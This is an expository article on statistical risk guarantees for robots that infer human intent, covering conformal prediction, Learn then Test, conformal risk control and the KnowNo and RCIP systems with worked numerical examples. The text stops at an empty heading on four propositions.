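# Statistical Risk Guarantees for Robots That Act on Predicted Human Intent

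## A robot that must guess what a person wants

Robots that work with people often have to act before they know a person's *intent*, which is what the person wants or is about to do. No sensor can measure intent directly, so the robot infers it from what the person has said and done so far, and sometimes it infers wrongly. A statistical risk guarantee is one way to handle these mistakes. An engineer records a few hundred trials in which the person's intent is known, uses them to set how cautious the robot will be, and proves a bound on how often the robot will go wrong in new trials of the same kind.

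*Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a sorting task. A person has started sorting household objects into three bins, one for vegetables, one for toys and one for orange things, and a robot must continue. A toy crab clearly goes with the toys, but a carrot fits two bins. A vision-language model, a neural network that processes images and text together, receives the scene and gives each bin a confidence score for the carrot: 0.55 for vegetables, 0.37 for orange things and 0.08 for toys. The robot can act on the top guess and put the carrot with the vegetables, ask the person, or refuse to go on. In the example it asks, and the person wants the carrot in the orange bin, so the top guess was wrong. Risk guarantees concern how often such errors happen, which a single example cannot show.

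The model that produced the three scores is an *intent predictor*. A *policy* is the rule by which the robot chooses actions from what it has observed. "Use the top-scoring bin" is one policy, and "ask whenever the second score exceeds 0.3" is another. An *episode* is one complete run of the task with one person in one environment. A *loss* is a number for how badly a step went, such as 1 for a wrong bin and 0 for the right one. The *cumulative loss* is the sum of these over the episode, so an episode with two misplaced objects has a cumulative loss of 2. *Risk* is the expected loss over new episodes. If the loss is 1 when a bad event happens and 0 otherwise, risk is the probability of that event.

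Researchers sometimes use these terms more loosely than defined here. Lidard and colleagues promise a guarantee on "cumulative loss" on their project page, but on "risk" in the abstract of the published paper. "Risk" fits the paper's mathematics better. The robot's planner minimises a sum of costs, but the guarantee applies to an expected loss between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the robot's options leave out the right action.

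A robot's success rate depends heavily on whether one counts steps or episodes. In the sorting experiment that Lidard and colleagues ran on a real robot arm, a policy of always taking the top guess got 88% of steps right but only 58% of whole six-step episodes. If mistakes were independent across steps, about 46% of episodes (0.88⁶) would have no mistakes. The observed figure is higher, which suggests that errors cluster in episodes where the bins are confusing. Steps within an episode are therefore poor substitutes for independent trials, and the episode is the natural unit to sample.

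### Why a score of 0.55 is not a frequency

A predictor of this type computes a raw number for each intent, then exponentiates these numbers and divides each result by their sum, an operation called softmax. The outputs are positive and add up to one whatever the raw numbers were, so they always look like probabilities. But the calculation does not ensure that an intent given 0.55 is the right one 55 times in a hundred.

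The scores are arbitrary because they depend on the *temperature*, a constant by which engineers divide the raw numbers before the softmax. Halving the temperature changes the carrot's scores to 0.68, 0.31 and 0.01, and doubling it changes them to 0.45, 0.37 and 0.17. The ranking stays the same, so the robot's top guess is right exactly as often as before. The top score was 0.55 at the original temperature. At most one of 0.68, 0.55 and 0.45 can be the true frequency, and quite possibly none of them is.

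A confidence score is *calibrated* if it matches the actual frequency of success. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, write this condition as P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c, where C is the confidence a robot reports and Y is 1 if it succeeds. For example, a calibrated robot should succeed in 80% of the trials where it reports 80% confidence. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, computed by grouping trials into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between mean confidence and actual success rate across the bins. Zollo and Zemel measured it for four models that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into motor commands, and found them systematically over- or underconfident. They tested the models only in simulation, so it is less certain how large the problem is on physical robots than that it exists.

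*VL-Calibration* analyzed 1,000 hand-checked samples in 2026 and found that confident errors in models that work from images come mainly from visual details the model has misperceived or invented. A predictor that mistakes an orange toy for a pepper can put the carrot among the "vegetables" with a high score and no outward sign of error.

One remedy is to adjust the confidence scores after training. Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle (2026) did this in *When to Act* for assistive devices that predict a user's next everyday action, and cut miscalibration by about a factor of ten with no change in accuracy. The device then acts only when the adjusted confidence is high. But the adjustment is itself estimated from limited data, and a smaller average gap between confidence and accuracy does not bound how often the device will act wrongly. Conformal prediction provides such a bound without adjusting the scores,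 because it uses only their ordering.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single best guess with a *prediction set*, the set of intents that the robot still treats as possible. The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, splits the data between training and calibration. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces it to Papadopoulos and colleagues in 2002. For a predictor that gives each intent a confidence, the method works as follows.

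1. Train the predictor and freeze it. Then collect n fresh cases, with known intents, that played no part in the training. These form the *calibration set*.
2. For each calibration case, compute how badly the prediction fitted: one minus the confidence that the predictor gave to the *true* intent. Had the carrot been a calibration case, its score would be 1 − 0.37 = 0.63.
3. Choose a risk limit α, the highest error rate the user accepts. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the k-th, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Call this cut-off q.
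4. In a new case, put into the prediction set every intent whose score would be q or less, which is to say every intent with a confidence of at least 1 − q. The number 1 − q is the *threshold*, λ.

Take 400 cases and a limit of 15%. Then (400 + 1) × 0.85 = 340.85, which rounds up to 341, and the cut-off is the 341st smallest score. Lidard and colleagues also calibrated on 400 scenarios, with a 15% limit for their navigation tasks and 25% for sorting; at 25% this recipe would take the 301st. (Their own method, Risk-Calibrated Interactive Planning or RCIP, picks the threshold by a statistical test instead, which also lets it control losses other than a missing answer.)

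What the robot does with the carrot depends on the scores from the 400 cases. In an invented example, if the 341st score is 0.70, the threshold is 0.30, the set contains vegetables and orange things, and the robot asks. If the score is 0.60, the threshold is 0.40, the set contains only vegetables, and the robot puts the carrot in the wrong bin without asking. If the score is 0.40, the threshold is 0.60, the set is empty, and the robot stops. The mistake in the second case does not violate the guarantee, which allows an error rate of up to 15%.

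In the same three cases, the robot acts when the set holds one intent, asks when it holds several, and stops when it is empty. If people answer truthfully and the robot can carry out whatever it decides on, it can fail only when the true intent is missing from the set. A 15% limit on how often the set misses the true intent is therefore also a 15% limit on how often the robot fails. Neither condition is trivial. Lidard and colleagues name the second as the main limitation of their work, because the limit on failures no longer holds if the controller carries out the right action badly.

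### Why the set contains the true intent often enough

Statisticians say the set *covers* when it contains the true intent, and they call a failure to cover *miscoverage*. The proof that the probability of miscoverage is at most α is short and relies on only one property of the data.

That property is *exchangeability*, which means that the joint distribution of a sequence of cases does not depend on their order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but so are some dependent draws. For example, a warehouse manager might pick 400 of 500 workers at random for calibration, then send the robot to one of the remaining 100, also chosen at random. These draws are dependent because no worker can be picked twice, but they are exchangeable because the worker who meets the calibrated robot was equally likely to be any of the 401 selected. Calibrating on the day shift and deploying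 on the night shift would break exchangeability.

Now let s₁, …, sₙ be the calibration scores and let s* be the score of the true intent in the new case. The robot cannot compute s*, since it does not know the true intent, but the number exists. By step 4 the set covers exactly when s* ≤ q, and q is the k-th smallest calibration score. This in turn happens exactly when s* ranks k-th or lower among all n + 1 scores, its own included. Because the predictor was frozen beforehand, every score comes from its case by the same formula, and so the scores are exchangeable too. Leaving ties aside, s* is then equally likely to hold any of the n + 1 ranks. Hence

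P(the set covers) = k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α,

where the inequality holds because k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded *up*. Ties can only raise the probability.

In the worked case, the 341st score gives coverage of 341/401, or 85.04%. The 340th score, chosen by taking 85% of 400, would give 340/401, or 84.79%, just below the 85% target. The formula includes the "+ 1" to count the new case along with the 400 others, since it could have changed places with any of them. With 400 cases and a limit below 1/401, or about 0.25%, k exceeds 400, so there is no kth score. The set must then include every intent, and the robot asks every time if there is more than one.

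The argument doesn't depend on the quality of the predictor. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, concede that this looks too good to be true, but explain that a bad predictor produces larger sets. If the three bin scores were pure noise, each bin would be in the set about 85% of the time, and the set would contain 2.55 of the three bins on average. The guarantee would still hold, but the robot would ask the person about nearly every object.

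### "Finite-sample" and "distribution-free"

Almost every result of this kind is described with these two adjectives, and both are easy to over-read. *Finite-sample* means that the inequality holds for the number of cases one has, whether 400 or 40, while many classical results hold only as the amount of data grows without limit. The term does not mean that 40 cases serve as well as 400, or that any particular 400 will achieve the promised rate. The probability in the proof is an average over the draw of the calibration set as well as over the new case. Once the calibration set is fixed, the true coverage is fixed too, at some value above or below the target.

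Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of coverage across calibration sets. For 400 cases and a 15% limit, it is Beta(341, 60) when there are no ties. Its mean is 85.04% and its standard deviation is about 1.8 percentage points, so most calibration sets produce a robot with coverage between 81% and 89%. A little under half produce one with coverage below 85%. An engineer who will calibrate once and ship the result may reasonably also want a high probability that the calibration set they use gives at least 85% coverage.

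*Distribution-free* means that the proof assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution from which people, objects and rooms are drawn, which need not be normal, smooth or known. But the cases seen in calibration and in use must come from the same distribution, or at least be exchangeable, so the guarantee may not hold if the robot is moved to a different kitchen. The guarantee is also *marginal*, meaning that it holds on average over everyone the robot might meet, and the errors may fall mostly on a few of them.

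### Three positions

One of three broad answers to the carrot problem is to calibrate on data. Its supporters set the robot's caution from recorded episodes and claim a bounded error rate for similar future episodes. The second answer is to give the robot a belief, which is a probability distribution over intents. The robot updates this belief with each observation and uses it to choose the action with the lowest expected loss. In *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026), for instance, a robot that assists a human operator merges each new set of model confidences with its previous belief, so that one odd camera frame does not redirect it. The third answer is to plan for the worst case by listing the intents the person might have and choosing the plan whose worst outcome across the list is least bad. Lidard and colleagues consider this approach prone to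 excessive caution when one plan must suit everybody.

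## From calibration episodes to a bound on expected loss

Split conformal prediction limits how often the prediction set leaves out the true intent, but it treats every miss the same. Many of a robot's mistakes vary in severity. Misplacing four objects is worse than misplacing one, and dropping a glass is worse than putting a carrot in the wrong bin. Three papers from 2021 and 2022 extended the guarantee from misses to any *bounded* loss, meaning a loss that cannot exceed a known maximum B.

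An engineer who calibrates a robot chooses among *settings*, which are values of the threshold λ and of any other adjustable number, such as the softmax temperature. A lower threshold puts more intents in the set, so the robot asks more often and errs less. Each setting has a true risk R(λ), which nobody can observe, and an *empirical risk* R̂(λ), which is its average loss over the n calibration episodes. Choosing the setting with the lowest empirical risk does not guarantee a low true risk. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) explain in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* that when there are many settings to choose from, some look good only because the calibration data happened to suit them, and a search for the lowest empirical risk favours those settings. All three methods therefore require the empirical risk to be below the limit α by some margin.

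### An upper bound on the risk

Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, add the margin to the empirical risk to get an upper confidence bound, a number that lies at or above the true risk with probability at least 1 − δ. The simplest margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded numbers can stray from its mean. For losses between 0 and 1 the bound is

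R̂⁺(λ) = R̂(λ) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

With 400 episodes and δ = 0.01, the margin is 0.076. The engineer starts from the most cautious setting, raises the threshold while the bound stays below α, and keeps the last value that passed. This gives an (α, δ) guarantee, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the chosen setting has a true risk of at most α.

The engineer examines many thresholds, but the confidence bound holds only for one threshold fixed in advance. Bates and colleagues solve this problem by assuming that a larger set never increases the loss. The true risk then rises steadily with the threshold and reaches α at some value λ*. The procedure can fail only if it chooses a threshold above λ*, which happens only if the bound at λ* falls below the true risk there. Since λ* is fixed, the probability of this is at most δ.

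### Learn then Test

Assuming that the loss moves in only one direction as a setting increases is convenient, but it rules out many settings an engineer might want to tune. Raising the temperature, for example, can make the robot safer or less safe. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) removes this assumption by treating the choice of a setting as a series of hypothesis tests.

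1. List a finite number of settings and put them in an order before looking at the calibration data, usually from the most cautious to the boldest.
2. For each setting, state the hypothesis that its risk is above α. To reject this hypothesis is to certify the setting.
3. Compute a *p-value* for each setting from its empirical risk. If the hypothesis is true, the p-value falls to u or below with probability at most u, for every u between 0 and 1.
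4. Go through the settings in order and certify each one whose p-value is at most δ. Stop at the first that fails, and certify nothing after it.

For a loss between 0 and 1 the method uses the Hoeffding-Bentkus p-value,

p = min{ exp(−n·h(min(R̂, α), α)), e·P(Bin(n, α) ≤ ⌈nR̂⌉) },

where h(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)), and Bin(n, α) is the number of failures in n independent trials that each fail with probability α. The first term is a sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality. The second rests on a result by Bentkus, that a loss between 0 and 1 can produce a misleadingly low average at most e (about 2.72) times as often as a yes-or-no loss with the same mean. Both terms are valid bounds, so one may use the smaller. If the loss really is yes-or-no, the factor e is unnecessary and the plain binomial probability will do.

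Suppose the risk limit is 15%, δ = 0.01, and thresholds of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25 produce 14, 26, 38 and 45 failures in 400 episodes. The first three thresholds pass, the third with a p-value of about 0.002. The fourth has an empirical risk of 11.25%, which is under the limit, but its p-value is 0.05, above δ, so testing stops. A fifth threshold would not be certified even if it had produced only ten failures.

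The procedure can test every setting at the full level δ because it stops at the first one it fails to certify. It therefore cannot certify any setting whose true risk exceeds α unless it certifies the first such setting in the order. Because the order was fixed in advance, that setting is fixed too, and its p-value is at most δ with probability at most δ. The chance of certifying any setting whose true risk exceeds α is therefore at most δ, however long the list.

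With probability at least 1 − δ, every certified setting keeps the expected loss within the limit, so the user may pick any of them for any reason. For example, an engineer can deploy the certified setting that produced the fewest questions on the same 400 episodes. Reusing the episodes this way would invalidate the guarantee if it covered only one setting at a time. If no setting is certified, the engineer must accept a higher limit, collect more data or improve the predictor.

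A single sequence works badly if the safest settings are in the middle of the order, since a failure at the first step ends the search. *Learn then Test* allows several starting points, each with an equal share of δ. If every setting is a starting point, this becomes the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of settings and needs no order. The method also handles several risks at once, such as the error rate and the help rate. For each setting, the largest of the p-values for the separate risks is a valid p-value for the hypothesis that at least one risk exceeds its limit. Lidard and colleagues built RCIP on this multi-risk version.

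### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, went back to the style of argument behind split conformal prediction and got a much smaller margin, in exchange for a weaker guarantee. Their rule is to choose the boldest setting for which

(n/(n + 1))·R̂(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The left-hand side is the average loss over n + 1 episodes, with the new episode's unknown loss set to its maximum possible value. The expected loss in the new episode is then at most α.

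To see why, consider an oracle rule with access to all n + 1 losses that chooses the least cautious setting whose average loss is at most α. If the episodes are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss under the oracle's setting equals that average and is at most α. The engineer's rule replaces the missing loss with B, so it never chooses a less cautious setting than the oracle. If more caution never raises the loss in any episode, the loss under the engineer's setting is no higher than under the oracle's. The theorem also requires the most cautious setting to keep the loss at or below α in every episode, so that an acceptable setting always exists. When the loss is a missing intent, a robot that can ask about everything and gets truthful answers meets this condition.

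If episodes are independent and losses vary smoothly enough across them, the expected loss is also only slightly below the limit α. It is at least α − 2B/(n + 1), or 14.5% with 400 episodes and a 15% limit. When the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the rule reduces to split conformal prediction.

### What the stricter rule buys

For a yes-or-no loss, one can compare the methods by how many failures each allows in 400 episodes under a 15% limit. Conformal risk control allows k failures if (k + 1)/401 ≤ 0.15, so the maximum is 59. These are the same 59 cases that lie above the 341st score in split conformal prediction. The other rows of the table use δ = 0.01.

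| Rule | Failures accepted out of 400 |
|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 59 |
| Learn then Test, one sequence, exact binomial p-value | 43 |
| Learn then Test, one sequence, Hoeffding-Bentkus p-value | 41 |
| Learn then Test, 20 starting points, Hoeffding-Bentkus p-value | 35 |
| Learn then Test, Bonferroni over 2,000 settings, Hoeffding-Bentkus p-value | 29 |

The difference between 59 and 41 comes from what each method averages over. Conformal risk control averages over the calibration set as well as the new episode, so, as with split conformal prediction, a little under half of all calibration sets leave the robot over the limit. At 41 misses the expected miss rate is about 10.5%, and only some 0.35% of calibration sets leave the robot above 15%. (This is well below δ because the p-value includes the factor e, which a yes-or-no loss does not need.)

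The stricter rule makes the robot ask more often than a 15% limit requires. Whether that is worthwhile depends on who bears the risk of an unlucky calibration. A manufacturer that calibrates each of a thousand robots on its own data and answers only for the fleet's average can reasonably use conformal risk control. A hospital that calibrates one robot once has no fleet to average over, so I expect most buyers in that position to want the stricter rule.

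*Learn then Test* requires independent draws from one distribution, while conformal risk control requires only exchangeability. This difference rarely matters when the people in the episodes are sampled from a large population.

### Losses that do not fall steadily as caution rises

Suppose the loss is 1 for choosing a wrong bin and 0.2 for asking a question. As the robot becomes more cautious, its loss first falls because it makes fewer mistakes, then rises because it asks about everything. The last step in the proof of conformal risk control no longer works for such a loss, and Angelopoulos and colleagues show by example that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to B, whatever the limit.

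*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) reworks that example to show when the damage is serious. Each of m settings fails with probability p, independently of the others, and one last setting never fails. If q is the chance that a bad setting looks acceptable in calibration, the expected loss is p(1 − (1 − q)^m). With p = 20%, a 15% limit and 400 episodes, a bad setting looks acceptable only if it fails 59 times or fewer, which has a probability of about 0.4%. With 20 bad settings, the rule selects one of them about 8% of the time, and the expected loss is 1.6%, well under the limit. With 2,000, it almost always selects one, and the expected loss is 20%. Neighbouring thresholds on a real robot mostly fail in the same episodes, so searching over many of them raises the expected loss less than in this example.

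The crudest repair makes the loss steady by replacing the loss at each setting with the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee but can make it useless. In the example with questions, the most cautious robot asks about every object and has a loss of 0.2. The repaired loss therefore never drops below 0.2, and no setting can meet a 15% limit, even if a setting in the middle has a true risk of 5%. A single sequence in *Learn then Test* also fails here if it begins at the cautious end. It can succeed with 20 starting points spread over the range, but a setting is then accepted with at most 35 failures' worth of loss instead of 41.

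Aldirawi and colleagues instead keep the rule of conformal risk control and work out how far it can overshoot. For m settings and independent episodes, provided that the most cautious setting has a true risk of at most α, the expected loss is at most α + D, where

D = B√(ln(2m) / 2n) + B / (2√(2n ln(2m))).

For 20 settings and 400 episodes, D is about 0.077, so a nominal limit of 15% guarantees only that the average risk is at most 22.7%. To guarantee 15%, the engineer must run the rule at 7.3%, which allows at most 28 failures for a yes-or-no loss. *Learn then Test* allows more failures, and its guarantee implies an average risk of at most 15.85% (a 1% chance of the worst possible risk, and 15% otherwise). It looks like the better choice at this sample size. D shrinks with more data, to 0.018 for 100 settings and 10,000 episodes. Aldirawi and colleagues also prove that some distributions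 cause an overshoot of order √(ln m / n), so a better proof could not remove it for this rule.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) shows that the earlier proof uses monotonicity only to ensure that the procedure is *stable*, which roughly means that adding or removing one episode does not change the setting in a way that raises the average loss. Stability alone is enough for risk control, and if a procedure is stable up to an amount β, its expected loss exceeds α by at most β. If the loss varies smoothly with the setting and the empirical risk crosses α steeply and only once, this excess shrinks like 1/n rather than 1/√n.

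One of Angelopoulos's applications fits a robot that acts only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. The engineer wants to limit the share of errors *among the occasions when it acts*, and this share can go up or down as the threshold rises. The overshoot above the limit α is then at most 2·max(α, 1 − α)·E[K]/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration episodes and K is the largest number of places the chosen threshold moves in the ranking of confidence scores when one episode is removed. With a 15% limit, 400 episodes and an average K of 2, this is less than one percentage point. But the engineer has to estimate the average of K, which Angelopoulos suggests doing by resampling the calibration data, so the bound depends on the accuracy of that estimate. *Learn then Test* does not need this quantity.

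### Cumulative loss

These theorems concern a list of bounded numbers, each of which can summarise a whole episode rather than a single step. To control a cumulative loss, we treat each episode as one data point and divide the sum of its step losses by its maximum possible value. For an episode of T steps, each with a loss of at most b, the largest possible sum is Tb. In a six-step sorting task where each wrong bin adds a loss of 1, an episode with two errors has a normalised loss of 2/6. Allowing an average of one error per episode corresponds to a limit α of 1/6.

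Errors that cluster within an episode do no harm here, as long as one episode's sum is independent of the next.

A fixed budget on the raw sum of errors is harder to certify over a longer horizon. Suppose the budget is one error per episode, with 400 calibration episodes, δ = 0.01 and the Hoeffding-Bentkus p-value. The robot may then average up to 0.69 errors per episode in calibration if episodes have 6 steps, 0.41 if they have 20, and only 0.09 if they have 60. At 88 steps or more, even 400 episodes without an error are not enough to certify the budget.

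Without further assumptions, no method could do better than this inequality on a perfect record. Suppose a robot works flawlessly in 189 episodes out of 190 and gets all 200 steps wrong in the remaining one. Its expected number of errors per episode is 200/190, which is over budget, yet it has a 12% chance of completing 400 calibration episodes without an error. A method that certified any robot with 400 error-free episodes would therefore wrongly certify this one 12% of the time, when the guarantee allows only a 1% chance of failure.

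A better inequality helps when the record is not perfect. The Hoeffding-Bentkus bound depends on the range of the loss but not its variance. Bates and colleagues recommend a bound by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, which is tighter when the sums vary little between episodes. The engineer can also change the target. A budget that grows with the length of the task, such as one error per 20 steps, keeps α constant. The engineer could instead limit the probability that the sum exceeds the budget, which turns the episode into a yes-or-no loss whatever its length. This limits how often bad episodes happen but not how bad they are. Farzaneh and Simeone describe a related extension of *Learn then Test* to quantiles of the loss, such as the level that 90% of episodes stay below.

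### Which episodes count as evidence for a setting

For one-step predictions, a single recording can test every threshold. The person wanted the carrot in the orange bin whatever the robot's threshold was, so the engineer can compute afterward whether each threshold would have kept "orange" in the set. This doesn't work for a task with several steps, because the robot's actions can change what the person does next. If the robot puts the carrot in the wrong bin at step two, the person may take it out again, explain the rule, or give up and sort the rest alone. A recording of a cautious robot that asked at step two contains none of these reactions. The risk of a setting is the expected loss over episodes *run under that setting*, so the p-value is valid only if the empirical risk comes from such episodes or from data that can substitute for them.

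The direct solution is to run new episodes for each setting, but this is slow. Lidard and colleagues needed about eight hours to collect 400 calibration episodes on their robot hardware, so 20 settings would take about 160 hours. Testing the settings in a fixed order saves some of this time, since the engineer can stop collecting data once a setting fails.

Adaptive Learn then Test, which *Conformal Calibration* (2025) describes for wireless networks, saves more episodes by testing in rounds and dropping poor settings early. It replaces p-values with e-values, which are like the capital of a gambler who bets against the hypothesis that the risk is above α. For a 15% limit, the capital can grow by 7.5% after each success and shrink by 42.5% after each failure. If the true risk is 15% or more, the game is fair or unfavourable, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 100 times the initial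 stake is at most 1%. The engineer can therefore check after every episode and certify the setting as soon as the capital reaches that level. A robot whose true failure rate is 5% would typically need around 110 episodes.

Stand-in data can take even less effort to collect. Lidard and colleagues calibrate on histories in which the robot has acted correctly at every earlier step. If people answer its questions truthfully, a deployed robot follows such a history until its first miss, which already makes the episode a failure. Later steps cannot make a yes-or-no loss any worse, but they could greatly increase a cumulative loss, so this shortcut does not extend to cumulative losses.

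Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, estimate a candidate policy's risk before anyone runs it by taking a weighted average of the losses recorded under a policy already known to be safe. If the safe policy guesses in 20% of ambiguous cases and asks in 80%, while the candidate would guess in 60% and ask in 40%, then each recorded guess counts three times and each recorded question counts half. Because a more cautious policy does not always have a lower loss, they search from the safe end and accept a candidate only if every more cautious one also passes. Their finite-sample guarantee also relies on a form of stability. They tested the method on medical question answering, active learning and the design of biological molecules. A robot would add a difficulty, because the weights multiply over the steps of an episode, and six recorded guesses in a row would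 count 3⁶ = 729 times. If the safe policy never guesses, there are no recorded guesses to reweight.

Another option is to bound the effect of the policy change. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026), a work on safety controllers, states that its calibrated threshold is valid only for the policy that produced the data, and that the next policy needs an additional offset. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) sets the offset to the size of the policy change multiplied by a constant for how strongly the resulting trajectories respond to it. A robot that changes its behaviour gradually can then keep its guarantee by using a wider safety margin after each larger change.

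## When should the robot ask? Two calibrated systems, KnowNo and RCIP

A robot that asks about everything can meet any error limit, so calibration is only worth the effort if the robot can stay within the limit while asking much less. The theorems don't determine how much less, because that depends on what the predictor scores and how the robot turns scores into actions. Anirudha Majumdar's group at Princeton and its collaborators worked this out in detail for two systems. KnowNo (2023) applies conformal prediction to plans written by a language model. RCIP (2024), the source of the carrot example, tunes the softmax temperature along with the threshold and lets the user limit questions as well as errors.

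### KnowNo: plans as a multiple-choice question

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, consider a robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" in a kitchen with one plastic bowl and one metal bowl. A language model can write a plan for this, but the probability it gives to a sentence depends heavily on the sentence's length, so a long correct plan may score below a short wrong one. KnowNo avoids this problem by using a multiple-choice question, in which every answer is one letter long. The model first writes four different next steps, labelled A to D, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model is then given all five options, and its probabilities for the five letters serve as confidence scores.

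In the bowl example, the plastic bowl scores 0.44, the metal bowl 0.41, and the other plans below 0.10. With a calibrated threshold of 0.21, two options remain, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. If only one had remained, the robot would have carried it out. If none of the listed steps is right, the person tells the robot what to do when the set contains the fifth option, and otherwise halts the task, which counts as a failure.

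The engineer calibrates on 400 labelled scenes. Labelling that many took Ren and colleagues about an hour and a half for one-step tasks and four hours for multi-step tasks. They want the guarantee to hold for the calibration set actually used, with δ = 0.01, so they calibrate at a stricter level than the limit. For a 15% limit, their formula allows 43 misses in 400, while ordinary split conformal prediction allows 59. A KnowNo robot with a 15% limit should therefore miss about 11% of the time. *Learn then Test* with an exact binomial p-value also allows 43 misses, because its calculation is equivalent to theirs.

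This approach is attractive because the guarantee holds even when the language model is bad. Ren and colleagues tested a robot with a mobile base and an arm in an office kitchen, with a target of 85% correct plans. Using the language model PaLM-2L, the robot planned correctly in 87% of cases and asked for help in 67%. They reran the planning with GPT-3.5, which had a strong bias towards the letters D and E whatever the options were. Correct plans stayed at 87%, and requests for help rose to 86%. Calibration had compensated for the bias by lowering the threshold, so nobody had to find or repair it.

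Simple Set is a simpler rule that skips calibration. It adds options, starting with the highest-scoring, until their scores sum to the desired success rate. When Ren and colleagues used it to sort toy food with a real arm, they had to set the target at 58% to get 76% success. In a later navigation task, Lidard and colleagues had to set it at 94% to get 86%. The scores were underconfident in the first task and overconfident in the second, and an engineer could not have known which without labelled data.

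KnowNo is also optimal in that, if the scores equal the true probabilities, no other method with the same coverage produces smaller sets on average. But users care about how often the robot asks, and average set size does not determine that. For example, sets that alternate between one and three options have the same average size as sets that always contain two, but the robot asks half the time in the first case and every time in the second. Ren and colleagues list directly minimising the number of questions as future work.

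### From steps to episodes

A robot that acts several times in an episode succeeds only if every step goes right. If it takes ten steps and misses are independent, 85% success over the episode requires 0.85^(1/10), or about 98.4%, at each step. An engineer could calibrate each step at that level, but misses tend to cluster in confusing episodes, so the requirement would usually be stricter than necessary and the robot would ask extra questions.

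KnowNo instead gives each calibration episode a single score, the model's lowest confidence in the right action at any step. If the right actions in a three-step episode scored 0.80, 0.35 and 0.60, the episode's score is 0.35. A threshold of 0.35 or less keeps the right action in the set at all three steps, and a higher one excludes it at least once. The engineer collects 400 of these scores and calibrates on them, treating each episode as a single case. Clustering then needs no separate correction, because an episode with four low scores counts as one miss, just like an episode with one.

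The robot cannot compute this minimum during a task because it has not yet seen the later steps. But the lowest score is above the threshold exactly when every score is, so the robot can apply the same threshold at each step and get the same result as judging the whole sequence at once.

What a robot sees at each step depends on its earlier actions. Ren and colleagues, and later Lidard and colleagues, therefore calibrate on histories in which every earlier action was correct. A deployed robot departs from these histories only by failing, so calibrating on them is enough to bound the share of failed episodes, but little else.

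KnowNo planned correctly in 76% of 50 trials on the real arm, against a 75% target, compared with 41% without questions. Each trial involved sorting three toy foods. The robot asked at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials, so a person had to be available in nearly every trial. Simple Set, tuned to the same success rate, asked at 72% of steps and in every trial.

### RCIP: intents, actions and two tuning knobs

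RCIP starts from a fixed list of intents that the engineer supplies. At each step the system does the following.

1. The predictor scores every intent on the list, given what has happened so far.
2. A planner works out the best action for each intent as if that intent were known. Lidard and colleagues used a learned driving policy, a shortest-path search or a pick-and-place routine, depending on the task.
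3. The scores of intents that call for the same action are added together.
4. The robot keeps every action whose pooled score reaches the threshold λ.
5. It acts if one action remains, asks if several do, and stops if none does.

RCIP works with actions to avoid pointless questions. It asks only if the answer would change what the robot does. Suppose the list for the carrot contains both "vegetables" and "produce", and both mean the same bin. A robot that counts intents would ask which of the two the person meant, but RCIP would not, because both lead to the same action.

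When RCIP asks for help, the person names an intent from the full list, and the robot carries out the best action for it. In KnowNo, the person chooses only among the options that had not been ruled out. Lidard and colleagues also argue that a fixed list is safer than letting a model write plans freely. When they asked GPT-4V, a vision-language model, for five ways to sort a carrot, several of its plans mentioned objects that were not in the picture or described bins ambiguously. The drawback of a fixed list is that the robot cannot act on an intent that is not on it.

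The paper defines the set of actions in two slightly different ways. In the main definition, an action enters the set only if at least one of its intents reaches the threshold alone, which makes the pooling redundant. In the definition for multi-step tasks, only the pooled score has to reach the threshold. Suppose the carrot's 0.55 for vegetables splits into 0.30 for "vegetables" and 0.25 for "produce", with 0.37 for orange things and a threshold of 0.35. Under the main definition, only the orange bin is in the set, so the robot acts. Under the other, the vegetable bin also enters with its pooled score of 0.55, so the robot asks. This difference affects the most striking experimental result.

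The engineer tunes the temperature θ together with λ. Changing the temperature can alter how scores rank across cases, though not how intents rank within a case, and the same threshold applies to every case. In a made-up example, the calibration set has two kinds of case. In ambiguous cases the scores are 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the true intent is the one with 0.34. In clear cases they are 0.60, 0.40 and almost zero, and the true intent is the one with 0.60. A threshold that covers the true intent in both kinds can be at most 0.34, so at least two intents always pass it and the robot asks every time. Halving the temperature changes the scores to 0.39, 0.34 and 0.27 in the ambiguous cases and to 0.69, 0.31 and almost zero in the clear ones. With a threshold of 0.33, the robot now asks only in the ambiguous cases and still covers the true intent in both kinds.

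Lidard and colleagues try 2,000 thresholds at each of five temperatures between 0.001 and 10, or 10,000 settings in all. They use *Learn then Test* because it lets them choose among the temperatures with the same 400 episodes, which ordinary conformal prediction does not.

### The four propositions

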